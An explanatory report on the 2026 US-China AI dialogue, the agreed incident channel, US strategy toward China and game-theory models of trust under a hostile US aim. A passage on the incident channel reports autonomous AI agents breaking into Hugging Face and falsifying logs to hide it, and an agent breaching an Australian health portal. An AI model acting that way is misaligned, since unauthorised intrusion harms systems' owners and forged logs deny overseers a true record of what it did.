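# Would US-China cooperation on AI survive open rivalry or a US aim of regime change?

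## The US-China talks on AI and what they have produced

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and since September 2026 their governments have held official talks about its dangers while competing to build the most capable systems. Both worry about dangers ranging from attacks on infrastructure to people using AI to help make biological weapons, according to *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an explainer by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times. Both also worry that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, could escape their operators' control. So far the talks have produced one confirmed session between senior officials, a promise to set up a warning line, and a spoken understanding about military decisions.

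If Washington announced that its official policy was to seek victory over China, or regime change there, meaning an end to Communist Party rule by force, pressure or subversion, Chinese leaders would have a plain reason to withhold anything that might help the United States. They might also have reasons to keep talking, since a runaway AI system or a misread cyberattack could harm China whatever Washington intended. Whether cooperation on AI survived would depend largely on what it involved. A frightened government would find it easier to keep a telephone line open than to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

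### The road to the first session

The first understanding of any substance came in November 2024, when President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that decisions to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands, according to the Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz). It was a statement of principle about one kind of decision, and it gave neither country a way to check on the other.

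The United States and China took up AI again during Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said during the visit that the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety, and that the United States could hold such talks because it was "in the lead" (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

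Part of the American interest came from alarm over Mythos, a powerful model from the US company Anthropic. White House officials acknowledged that such systems made a "channel of communication" with China essential, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. China suggested that Bessent and Liao Min, a vice finance minister, lead the talks. Few expected much from this arrangement, since neither man's ministry specialises in AI. The White House National Security Council and the State Department had led the American side at the previous government talks, in Geneva in 2024, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

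Bessent led the American side, as planned, and met Vice Premier He Lifeng, who is more senior than Liao, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York on 20 September. According to Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026), a Hungarian report that draws partly on Reuters, the Americans proposed a mechanism for sharing information about AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, and the two delegations did not discuss US limits on exports of advanced chips. Xinhua, China's state news agency, covered AI in a single sentence at the end of its report on the trade talks, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

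China's commerce ministry gave more detail eight days later. It said that Bessent and He had established an AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, and that the dialogue had already held its first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The AI talks are therefore part of a trade negotiation, whose current truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). If the trade negotiators stopped meeting, the AI dialogue would need a new forum.

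### Two lists of results

Xi's state visit to the United States followed on 23–25 September. On the morning of the 24th, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, but hours later Xi, standing beside him, spoke of a duty to manage AI and keep it under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, compared the two remarks and concluded that the administration's public posture and its private diplomacy were not fully consistent.

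On the summit's final day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House announced two results on AI in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Tulsa Today reprinted as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The next day the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

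Both lists contain the same two main items. The two governments establish a dialogue to exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits, and they agree to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The lists differ in several other places.

The two governments' accounts differ most visibly over the name. Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, to "artificial intelligence", and the White House reported that both leaders had agreed to adopt it. The Chinese list uses "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents" and mentions no agreement on terminology. When journalists asked about this on 26 September, the foreign ministry said that it respected the American wording and that the parties could keep discussing it as the technology developed, according to World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向*. The two names probably mean the same thing, since the Trump administration uses SI for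 AI in general. But the White House reported an agreement where Beijing had only said it respected the term, and without a joint text each government can keep giving its own account.

The two versions also give slightly different dates for the next exchange, "by November 2026" in the American and "in November 2026" in the Chinese. The Chinese list ends with a promise that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House recorded that Trump had argued for three-way arms control talks with Russia, which the Chinese list omits.

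The two governments disagree about what the dialogue is for. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On the day Stan's report appeared, Guo said that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. He described the talks with Washington as part of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", Beijing's name for cooperation with limited competition (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*). A day later Trump said that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI at all, because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals (Lianhe Zaobao, *中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题*).

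### The Shenzhen understanding

By November the American tone had warmed. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent, speaking in New York on 10 November, said the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and repeated that they had agreed on a direct line for serious incidents. He also made clear that the competition would continue.

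Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". His remarks, quoted at length in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026), contain two different rules. A rule covering "any military decisions" that SI makes would apply even to the choice of a single target, whereas one covering only major actions might require no more than a general's signature on a whole campaign.

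No Chinese or American document settles which he meant. No written statement released after the talks mentioned the understanding, according to the US government broadcaster VOA. In its account of the meeting, China's foreign ministry wrote that the two countries should prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control, but it did not mention limits on military systems, Centrum.cz reported. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. For now, the only evidence for the understanding is one participant's account. It covers more than the 2024 nuclear statement did, but commits the two militaries to less than it first appears to.

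Bessent also explained why he thought such agreements were possible. He told CNBC that keeping a human in charge of major operations had "nothing to do with competition", while in the SI race the United States "must stay ahead". This is compartmentalisation, which means continuing to cooperate on one issue whatever happens on others. Much of the doubt is about whether China would accept it under an openly hostile American policy. Trump separated cooperation from competition less clearly. In the same round of comments, he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" but also spoke of "joint guardrails" and of working with Xi on "reasonable regulations", an idea he had rejected less than two months before.

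### Did the November session take place, and does the channel work?

*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an undated report from the Taiwanese news site UDN, said the two sides had set the next session of the dialogue for 27 November. On 24 November, a caption in a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the session as due that month. By the first days of December, neither government had publicly reported a session. Xinhua had reported the New York round within a day, so the lack of a report is some evidence that the session did not happen, though a postponement or a deliberately quiet meeting would look the same from outside. The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen might satisfy the American phrase "by November", but Bessent had presented that meeting as a way to advance the dialogue, which he leads with He Lifeng. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

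The two governments have agreed to build the incident channel, but neither has announced that it is in use. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) observed that no one knew which incidents would trigger a call or what the caller would have to disclose. Seven weeks later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the line or what would follow an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

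The line would be for incidents like two that happened recently. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built on models from the US company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide the break-in. An OpenAI agent also breached a government health portal in Australia. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Washington would have needed a fast and believable way to tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack.

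Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, set out the necessary steps in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Each government must first require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, so that it knows about them. The two governments must then agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. Agreeing on the threshold is the hard part. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The governments would notify each other far more often under Triolo's threshold than under Chan's, and each notification would reveal something about the sender's systems.

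Chinese negotiators appear to have had similar ideas. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by the Chinese state media account Yuyuan Tantian that cites people close to the negotiations, proposed that the November session settle which incidents count, how soon a government must report them, what it must share, and what happens if it fails to do so. It also proposed that the two governments first agree on how to grade risks, on the reasonable ground that they cannot coordinate their response to a major risk if they disagree about what counts as one.

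### Five levels of cooperation

The table lists five forms that cooperation on AI can take, from the least demanding for a government to the most.

| Level | What each government does | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Talking | Sends officials to exchange views on risks | Reached: one confirmed session, and discussions between the presidents |
| Warning of incidents | Tells the other promptly about serious AI accidents or attacks | Agreed in principle; no sign of a working channel |
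| Exchanging testing methods | Shows the other how it examines advanced models before release | Bessent expected it; no exchange announced |
| Parallel domestic rules | Places similar duties on its own developers, under its own law | No agreement |
| Verified limits on development | Restricts what its developers may build and lets the other check | No agreement and no known negotiation |

These forms of cooperation are ordered by how much a government gives up, from least to most. Talks require little more than officials' time. Giving a warning means admitting to a rival that something has gone wrong, and exchanging testing methods may reveal what a country's models can do and where they are weak. Parallel rules slow a government's own companies, which puts them at a disadvantage if the other government does not enforce its rules. Verified limits require the most, because each country must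 give up some capability and allow its rival some form of inspection of its laboratories or data centres.

The United States and China do not yet regulate AI jointly. The talks have placed no legal duty on developers in either country. Trump has said he intends "reasonable regulations", but no text of them exists. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested to Yuyuan Tantian that his state could try out cooperation while the federal government moved slowly.

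Separately from the talks, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and three other US companies that signed an accord with the Trump administration have agreed to hire outside auditors to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments are to the US government and don't depend on any step by China. They could still make later cooperation easier, since a government that hears about accidents from its own companies can later share that information with the other country.

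Experts doubt that the talks can achieve much more soon. Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, was more pessimistic. He said the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is still close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

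## Rivalry, victory and regime change as stated aims

The AI talks of 2026 took place under an American policy that called for staying ahead of China but not for removing its government. Some American politicians and former officials want something harsher. The words they use, such as "competition", "winning" and "victory", can stand for quite different aims, and the Chinese Communist Party would fare differently under each. Four of these aims matter here:

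- Managed competition means competing hard while keeping channels open to limit the risk of war and handle shared dangers. It has no finishing line, and the Party stays in power.
- Lasting superiority means keeping the United States ahead in wealth, technology and arms for decades. The Party stays in power but has to live with second place.
- Victory over the Party's strategy means making China's leaders abandon their ambitions to weaken the United States and reshape the world order. The Party could in principle survive this.
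- The end of Party rule means a different system of government in China. Regime change is the active pursuit of this aim.

A government can hold more than one of these aims at once. For instance, it may manage competition from day to day in the hope of staying ahead permanently.

### What Washington has put in writing

American presidents set out their aims abroad in a National Security Strategy. In the 2017 edition, the first Trump administration wrote that China and Russia wanted "a world antithetical to U.S. values and interests", and that China sought to displace the United States in the Indo-Pacific. Both passages appear in Asia Society's *Cooperate, Compete, Confront, or Conflict*. The administration also called the two countries "revisionist powers", as Gu notes in *China as a "near-peer"*. These passages are hostile, but they describe what China wants and do not call for a new government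 in Beijing. They treat the rivalry as a contest for position, which is closest to an aim of lasting superiority.

Secretary of State Mike Pompeo went further in his July 2020 speech, *Communist China and the Free World's Future*, saying that the free world "must triumph over this new tyranny" and must "induce China to change". He wanted to "engage and empower the Chinese people", whom he described as completely distinct from the Party, and he asked two well-known dissidents in the audience to stand for applause. Yet he denied that his policy was containment, and he never called outright for the Party to fall. The speech is therefore a call for victory over the Party's strategy, though parts of it lean towards ending the Party's rule.

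Pompeo did not think this ruled out agreements with Beijing. When the host asked whether the two countries could still reach and verify agreements, he said yes, and pointed to arms control with the Soviet Union. He added that each country would have to accept some intrusion, which communist governments dislike. The host also read out a complaint from Richard Haass of the Council on Foreign Relations that separating the Party from China was meant to make diplomacy impossible. Pompeo replied that the United States would go on dealing with the Party as China's government, but would not ignore the Chinese people. His optimism is little evidence of Beijing's view, since by his own account China had so far refused to join the nuclear talks he was offering.

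President Joe Biden then gave Beijing the opposite message. At a virtual summit in November 2021, he told Xi Jinping that the United States did not seek to change China's system, according to China Daily (2022). He also said that Washington did not want a new Cold War or a conflict with China, did not support independence for Taiwan, and was not reviving its alliances to oppose China. Secretary of State Antony Blinken publicly repeated the promise about China's system in May 2022, in *The (Biden) Administration's Approach to the People's Republic of China* (2022). Chinese officials had asked for such a promise when Blinken's deputy, Wendy Sherman, visited China in 2021, The Washington Times (2022) reported.

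According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Bali* (2022), Biden told Xi when they met again in November 2022 that the United States "respects China's system, and does not seek to change it". The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2022) covers managing the competition responsibly and keeping lines of communication open, but omits that assurance. Biden very probably gave it, since Blinken had already said much the same in public, but a later president can more easily drop an assurance that appears only in China's account of the meeting.

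In its October 2022 security strategy, the Biden administration sought lasting superiority over China through managed competition. It committed itself to "managing the competition between our countries responsibly", as quoted by Erickson (2022) in *New U.S. National Security Strategy*. It also gave priority to "maintaining an enduring competitive edge over the PRC", according to the text in IMR Media's *US Strategy to Out-compete China and Restrain Russia*.

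The second Trump administration states that goal more bluntly. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) opens with the aim of keeping America the "strongest, richest, most powerful, and most successful country for decades to come". It discusses ideology less than Biden's strategy did and, in a passage that The Daily Signal quotes, raises the possibility of a "genuinely mutually advantageous economic relationship with Beijing". Nadia Schadlow, who helped write the 2017 strategy, told the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, that she sensed a wish to keep lines open for a summit with China.

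The Pentagon's National Defense Strategy of January 2026 was more explicit. It said that the goal was to stop China from dominating the United States or its allies, and that this did not require regime change. Elbridge Colby, who became the Pentagon's policy chief in 2025, had taken a similar position at a conference in June 2024, where he preferred the more modest goal of preventing Chinese hegemony, according to The Washington Times (2024). At the same event, Bonny Lin, a former Pentagon adviser on China, said that Washington should try to affect China's conduct abroad and should not make ousting the Party a priority.

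Current American policy seeks lasting superiority while denying in writing that it seeks regime change, but this position may not last. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged that the 2025 security strategy was as likely to be forgotten as to prove foundational, and that a crisis over Taiwan could easily put great-power competition back at the centre of policy. According to Brookings' *How China reads the 2025 US National Security Strategy*, Chinese analysts noticed that the White House no longer called China a "strategic competitor", but saw this as a change of rhetoric more than of substance. They pointed out that parts of the annual US defence law still follow a logic of containment.

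### Constructive strategic stability

At the May 2026 summit, Xi defined "constructive strategic stability", Beijing's phrase for the relationship it wants. According to Xinhua's *New vision charts course for China, U.S. to get along*, it means a relationship with cooperation as the mainstay, moderate competition, manageable differences and a promise of peace. Xinhua added that the two countries should be "partners rather than rivals", and that the idea would guide relations for at least three years.

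Xi's definition resembles managed competition but requires more of Washington. Under managed competition, American officials can compete as hard as they like if they keep talking to Beijing, whereas Xi's definition requires the competition itself to be moderate. Beijing can argue that a new round of limits on chip sales is not moderate.

Trump appears to have accepted the phrase "constructive strategic stability" without defining it. ChinaFile's *We Can Live with China (But Drop 'Constructive Strategic Stability')* predicts that Chinese state media and foreign affairs analysts will now call any unwelcome American step a violation of a supposed consensus. It also warns that ordinary Americans may mistake Trump's use of the phrase for actual US policy. In 1997 Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced a "constructive strategic partnership", and China sent a delegation to the United States to find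 out what that meant. The article's author, who interpreted for the delegation for a week, says it went home without an answer. In 2013 Xi proposed a "new model of great power relations", which the Obama administration declined to adopt.

The two governments' statements in September fit this account. China's foreign ministry presented the AI dialogue as part of Xi's formula. The White House headed its list of results with the words "Fair and Reciprocal Relationship", which suggest a bargain over trade. Beijing treats Xi's formula as a standard for judging American conduct, while Washington seems to treat it as little more than a courtesy. If a US president declared that he sought victory, Chinese officials could say that he had broken an agreement between the two leaders, which would give them a ready reason to suspend the AI talks.

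### The 2024 argument over winning

The fullest public debate about a harsher aim took place in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* in 2024. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Mike Gallagher, a Republican who had chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, began it with the essay *No Substitute for Victory*. Both men had left office, so the essay was advocacy, not declared strategy. In the opening, which the Hudson Institute reprints, they accused Biden of seeking a short-term thaw instead of long-term victory over Chinese leaders' "malevolent strategy". They wrote that the United States "shouldn't manage the competition with China; it should win it".

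ChinaTalk's *What's the Endgame for US-China?* quotes a passage that describes a US victory in two parts. China's rulers would give up trying to prevail over the United States and its friends in a hot or cold war, and the Chinese people, including members of the elite, would "find inspiration to explore new models of development and governance". The first part is a victory over the Party's strategy. The second is hard to imagine with the Party still in charge, and ChinaTalk remarked that the two together looked to many readers "a lot like regime change".

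To get there, Pottinger and Gallagher wanted the United States to raise defence spending from about three per cent of national income to four or even five, reduce China's economic leverage, and recruit more allies. They accepted that this would mean more friction. In extracts quoted in CDR Salamander's *Keeping an Eye on the Long Game*, a sympathetic post by a naval blogger, they argued that the Chinese government "will never be a reliable partner" and that Biden's approach would bring little cooperation anyway. Someone who believes this has no strong reason to moderate American aims for the sake of an AI dialogue.

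*What Does America Want From China?*, by Doshi, Weiss and colleagues, collected the critics' answers in Foreign Affairs. Rush Doshi, who had recently worked on China policy in Biden's National Security Council, called the strategy a bad bet. He wrote that China was the first American competitor in a century with an economy more than 60 per cent the size of the American one, and that it had far more industrial and technological strength than the Soviet Union had. He argued that the United States should not plan on China's collapse. He added that the end of the Party would not necessarily produce a gentler China, since the end of communism in Russia had eventually led to Vladimir Putin.

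Doshi's objection about restraint matters most for cooperation. He argued that an explicit policy of ending Party rule would make the rivalry a matter of survival for China's leaders, who would have little reason to hold back if they thought Washington wanted total victory. He preferred "tactical reassurance", which means telling Beijing clearly what the United States is and is not doing on particular issues, such as technology or Taiwan. This would not settle the larger quarrel, but it would show that American aims had limits. The ChinaFile essay similarly predicts that both powers will compete with restraint as long as each believes that the other does not want total victory at any cost.

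Doshi cited the 2023 meeting in California between Biden and Xi, when they restored some military contacts and China acted against exports of the chemicals used to make fentanyl. Over roughly the same period, the Biden administration tightened its chip controls, began screening American investment in China, and signed a law to force the sale of TikTok by its Chinese owner. Doshi helped make this policy and had reason to present it favorably. Even so, the episode is good evidence that some cooperation can survive harsh measures. But Biden promised throughout that he did not want to change China's system, so the example doesn't show what would have happened without that promise.

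*Pottinger and Gallagher Reply* treats these gains as minor. It quotes Doshi's own book, which says that China repeatedly reneged on tactical concessions. It also notes that Biden warned Xi in March 2022 not to give Russia material support for its war in Ukraine, and that Xi gave it anyway, with only "token pushback" from Washington. It argues that managed competition had failed to restrain China on important matters.

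Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist at Cornell, and James Steinberg, a former deputy secretary of state, wrote about cooperation most directly in *The Perils of Estrangement*. They accepted that Pottinger and Gallagher did not call for forcible regime change, but expected that pair's tactics to produce a leadership "unwilling to cooperate on shared concerns", including new and potentially destabilising technologies. They also argued that outside pressure was as likely to strengthen authoritarian rule as to weaken it, because leaders could appeal to nationalism against a hostile foreign power.

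They gave no detailed cases to support the claim about pressure, and CDR Salamander asked for some, pointing to the eastern European countries that had escaped Soviet rule. ChinaTalk added that most experts think louder criticism of China's repression in Xinjiang led the Party to ease its controls a little. Pressure over a particular abuse may therefore work sometimes. An announced wish to see the Party gone is different, because the Party can't satisfy it by changing a policy.

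Paul Heer, formerly the US intelligence community's senior analyst on East Asia, thought the goal of regime change was inherent in the essay, whatever its authors said. He cited a May 2020 speech in which Pottinger, then in office, asked whether China might benefit from more populism, a force that pulls remote elites back "or pitches them overboard". Heer wrote that many China specialists took this as encouragement to overthrow the government, and that Chinese leaders probably did too. He also believed that Beijing wanted peaceful coexistence, but his evidence for this was weaker. He suggested that a much-quoted remark by Xi to Putin, about driving historic changes together, was a garbled translation. Pottinger and Gallagher checked the recording and found that the original Chinese supported the usual reading.

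### Does pressure make the Party less aggressive?

Pottinger and Gallagher answered the point about restraint with a theory from Richard Pipes, a historian who served on President Ronald Reagan's National Security Council. In 1984 Pipes argued that the Soviet government would become less aggressive only if it failed and worried about its ability to govern, not if it felt secure. If the same is true of China, a confident Party would be more dangerous than an insecure one, which is the reverse of Doshi's prediction. Pottinger and Gallagher concluded that the United States should do nothing to strengthen the Party. They denied that this was regime change and used Pipes's phrase for it, "letting Communism subvert itself".

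Historians dispute the Soviet precedent. In an essay reposted on the blog Diplomatizzando, one of Reagan's biographers gives Mikhail Gorbachev most of the credit for the Cold War's end. Even if Pipes was right, his theory does not fully support Pottinger and Gallagher's case, because it is about aggression. A government can be too weak to threaten its neighbours and still refuse to tell a rival about an accident with one of its AI systems. The theory also relies on the rival being weak, which doesn't depend on what Washington announces. ChinaTalk asked why the United States, if time favours it, should not simply avoid the words "regime change" and let its advantages grow. The best answer ChinaTalk could see was that Congress might not pay for a long contest unless politicians described China as the main enemy.

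Pottinger and Gallagher's better argument was that Chinese leaders had long thought the United States was trying to hold back their economy, even during the decades when it helped that economy grow. Doshi's own book described how the Party continued to feel existentially threatened even when American policy was friendly. The historian Stephen Kotkin told ChinaTalk that hardly anyone believes American officials when they deny trying to suppress China's rise. If Beijing already assumes the worst about American aims, an open declaration would do Washington less harm than Doshi feared.

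### Would Beijing see the difference between victory and regime change?

Pottinger and Gallagher distinguish their aim from regime change by method, rejecting force and subversion. Doshi quotes their essay as calling for a China "free from communist dictatorship", and they called a China that resembles Taiwan politically "the only workable destination". An American reader may find the distinction reasonable because war and prolonged economic pressure are very different policies, but a member of China's leadership would notice that both are meant to remove him from power. If regime change includes ending Party rule by pressure, what they propose comes very close to it.

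Chinese officials have heard threats in much milder language. In the same speech where Blinken denied wanting to transform China's system, he said that America's differences were with the Party and the government, not with the Chinese people. A week later, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called this an attempt to sever the bond between the two (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on June 2, 2022*, 2022). *Reality Check* (2022), a long rebuttal the ministry published later, described Blinken's policy as "full-blown containment and suppression". The American scholar David Shambaugh (2022) had thought it highly doubtful that Beijing would believe Blinken's reassurances.

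American conduct also makes rivalry harder to distinguish from an aim of regime change. The Quincy Institute's *Competition Versus Exclusion in U.S.–China Relations* argues that much of what Washington calls competition is exclusion, an effort to shut China out of the most valuable industries. Chinese leaders owe part of their legitimacy to growth, so on this view an attempt to keep the country permanently in second place threatens them at home and can look like an attack on the Party, whatever Washington calls it.

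Yet Beijing plainly cares about the words. Its officials asked Sherman for a promise about China's system, and the foreign ministry included Biden's version in its record of the Bali meeting. Xi said at that meeting that he took Biden's assurances very seriously, but he also told the Americans to stop "talking in one way and acting in another". In its rebuttal to Blinken, Beijing also listed the five assurances and demanded that Washington act on them. These demands serve as propaganda, since China can use a recorded promise to accuse the United States of breaking it. But they also show that Chinese leaders distinguish between an American government that accepts the Party's rule and one that does not, even if they doubt the assurances.

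Beijing would therefore be much more likely to notice the loss of that promise than the difference between "victory" and "regime change". A president who wanted only to defeat the Party's strategy could try to separate the two aims by saying that the US would leave the Party alone if it changed its conduct abroad. The Pentagon's 2026 wording would allow him to say this. Pottinger and Gallagher could not say it, because they think the only workable outcome is a China that the Party no longer rules.

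## How a stated aim changes the decision to cooperate

If a US president withdrew the promise to leave China's system alone, Chinese leaders would have to decide again whether each kind of cooperation on AI was worth the risk. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to show how they might decide. A hostile announcement might lead them to expect fewer future dealings with Washington, trust American officials less, or expect more harm from a betrayal. Nobody has measured these effects for the United States and China, so all the payoffs and probabilities below are illustrative.

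### When each side would gain by cheating

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Suppose two governments promise to tell each other about AI accidents, but each would most like to receive reports while hiding its own accidents. A government's payoff is T (the temptation) if it cheats while the other cooperates, R (the reward) if both cooperate, P (the punishment) if both cheat, and S (the sucker's payoff) if it cooperates while the other cheats. T is the highest, followed by R, P and S. If the governments deal with each other only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Both therefore cheat and get P, even though both would get the higher payoff R if they cooperated.

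Repeated dealings can change this. Axelrod and Hamilton, in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, studied how reciprocity can sustain cooperation between players who expect to meet again. Suppose each government cooperates until the other cheats, and never cooperates again after that. Let w be the weight that a government puts on the next round compared with the present one. Steady cooperation is then worth R/(1−w). Cheating brings T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + wP/(1−w). Cooperation is at least as good if

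w ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the lowest workable weight is 0.5, at which both courses are worth 6.

The weight w depends on how patient a government is and on how likely it thinks another round is. Rulers who expect to lose power therefore have less reason to protect a long relationship. Suppose Chinese leaders who felt secure would have a weight of 0.9. If they saw a 10 per cent chance of losing power before the next round, the weight would fall to 0.81, still well above the threshold of 0.5. The weight would reach the threshold if they saw a chance of about 44 per cent. Since the two governments plan AI talks only months apart, a hostile speech would have to frighten Chinese leaders very badly to end cooperation through this effect alone. The US government's weight might also fall. A president who expected the Party to be gone soon would have less to lose by cheating it,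 and Chinese leaders would have to allow for that.

The calculation also assumes that each player can see what the other has done. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) stressed the ability to distinguish cooperation from cheating, which AI accidents make difficult. If a government hides an accident in one of its laboratories, its rival may never find out, and so never punish the concealment. The repeated game also assumes that more rounds follow a betrayal, but a ruling party that fears overthrow may think that a bad enough betrayal would remove it from power.

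### When each side would cooperate if it trusted the other

Two governments may both prefer honest cooperation and still fail to achieve it. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) explained why, using Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. Hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who suspects that another will leave has good reason to leave first. In this game, the payoff from working together (R) is higher than the payoff from taking advantage of a partner (T). An AI system that had escaped its operators might create such a situation, since neither country would gain much by keeping the other ignorant of a danger that could reach both.

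The difficulty is that a government cannot be sure what its rival prefers. Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, built models in which some players would honestly return cooperation and others would exploit it. Trust, in his sense, is the probability that the rival is of the first kind. Call it p. A trustworthy government that cooperates can expect pR + (1−p)S, and one that refuses can expect pT + (1−p)P. Cooperation is the better choice if

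p ≥ (P−S)/((P−S)+(R−T)).

P−S is what a government loses by trusting a cheat, and R−T is what it gains by cooperating with an honest partner instead of taking advantage of it. In the table, R stays at 4, T at 3 and P at 2, and only S, the payoff to a betrayed government, changes.

| Form of cooperation | Payoff after a betrayal (S) | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | 1.95 | 0.05 |
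| Exchanges that reveal something, such as testing methods | 0 | 0.67 |
| Limits on AI whose betrayal could threaten the regime | −10 | 0.92 |

A government can use an incident channel with a rival it almost entirely distrusts, because it has little to lose if a call goes unanswered. But it needs to be nearly certain of the rival's good faith before it accepts limits that could cause it to lose power.

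Jervis thought the fear of being exploited had the strongest influence on whether countries cooperate, and that the worst form of exploitation was loss of sovereignty. In a stag hunt, a hunter who will starve if he doesn't eat that day may chase a rabbit instead, even if he trusts his companions. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was relaxed about revolutions on the Continent because they would not set off unrest at home, while Austria feared they would encourage groups within its own borders. On this reasoning, a ruling party that thought foreign pressure could bring it down would behave more like Austria. Jervis added that countries can lower the risk by breaking a large bargain into small ones, so that each can see whether the other has kept its word before much is at stake.

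Cooperation also requires each side to trust the other. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) derives the same threshold in different notation. In its version, the players choose at the same time, and cooperation collapses if either distrusts the other too much. Washington might fully trust Beijing and still stop cooperating because it knew that Beijing did not trust it and would therefore refuse to cooperate.

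### What a hostile declaration does to trust

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how far trust should fall. Suppose an untrustworthy American government would issue a hostile declaration with probability 0.6 and a trustworthy one with probability 0.2. The untrustworthy government is then three times as likely to issue it.

A Chinese official might start with trust of 0.7, meaning a 70% chance that the American government is trustworthy. Out of 100 hypothetical American governments, 70 would be trustworthy and 14 of those would issue the declaration, while 30 would be untrustworthy and 18 of those would issue it. Only 14 of the 32 governments that issue it are trustworthy, so the official's trust falls to about 0.44 after the declaration. An exchange of testing methods requires trust above 0.67, so the official would have accepted one before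 the declaration but would refuse it afterwards. The incident channel would survive because it requires much less trust.

Another official might start with trust of only 0.2. Four of the 20 trustworthy governments and 48 of the 80 untrustworthy ones issue the declaration, so trust falls to 4/52, or about 0.08. This official would already have refused everything except the incident channel, which needs trust of only 0.05, so the declaration doesn't end any cooperation.

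The result depends heavily on the assumption that a hostile declaration is three times as likely from an untrustworthy government. If American politicians of every kind attacked the Party to please voters, their words would be almost no evidence of which of them would keep an agreement. But a government that valued cooperation would usually have some reason to avoid a speech that endangered it, so an official declaration should be at least some evidence. A friendly promise is weaker evidence, because a government planning a betrayal would willingly make one too. This may partly explain why Chinese leaders asked for American assurances and then doubted them.

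A US president could want the Chinese Communist Party out of power and still prefer to exchange honest warnings about runaway AI with China, since an accident could harm Americans. Trust, as Kydd uses the term, concerns what a government would do in a particular bargain. Chinese officials might therefore sensibly lower their trust in American promises about chips or inspections much more than their trust in American accident reports.

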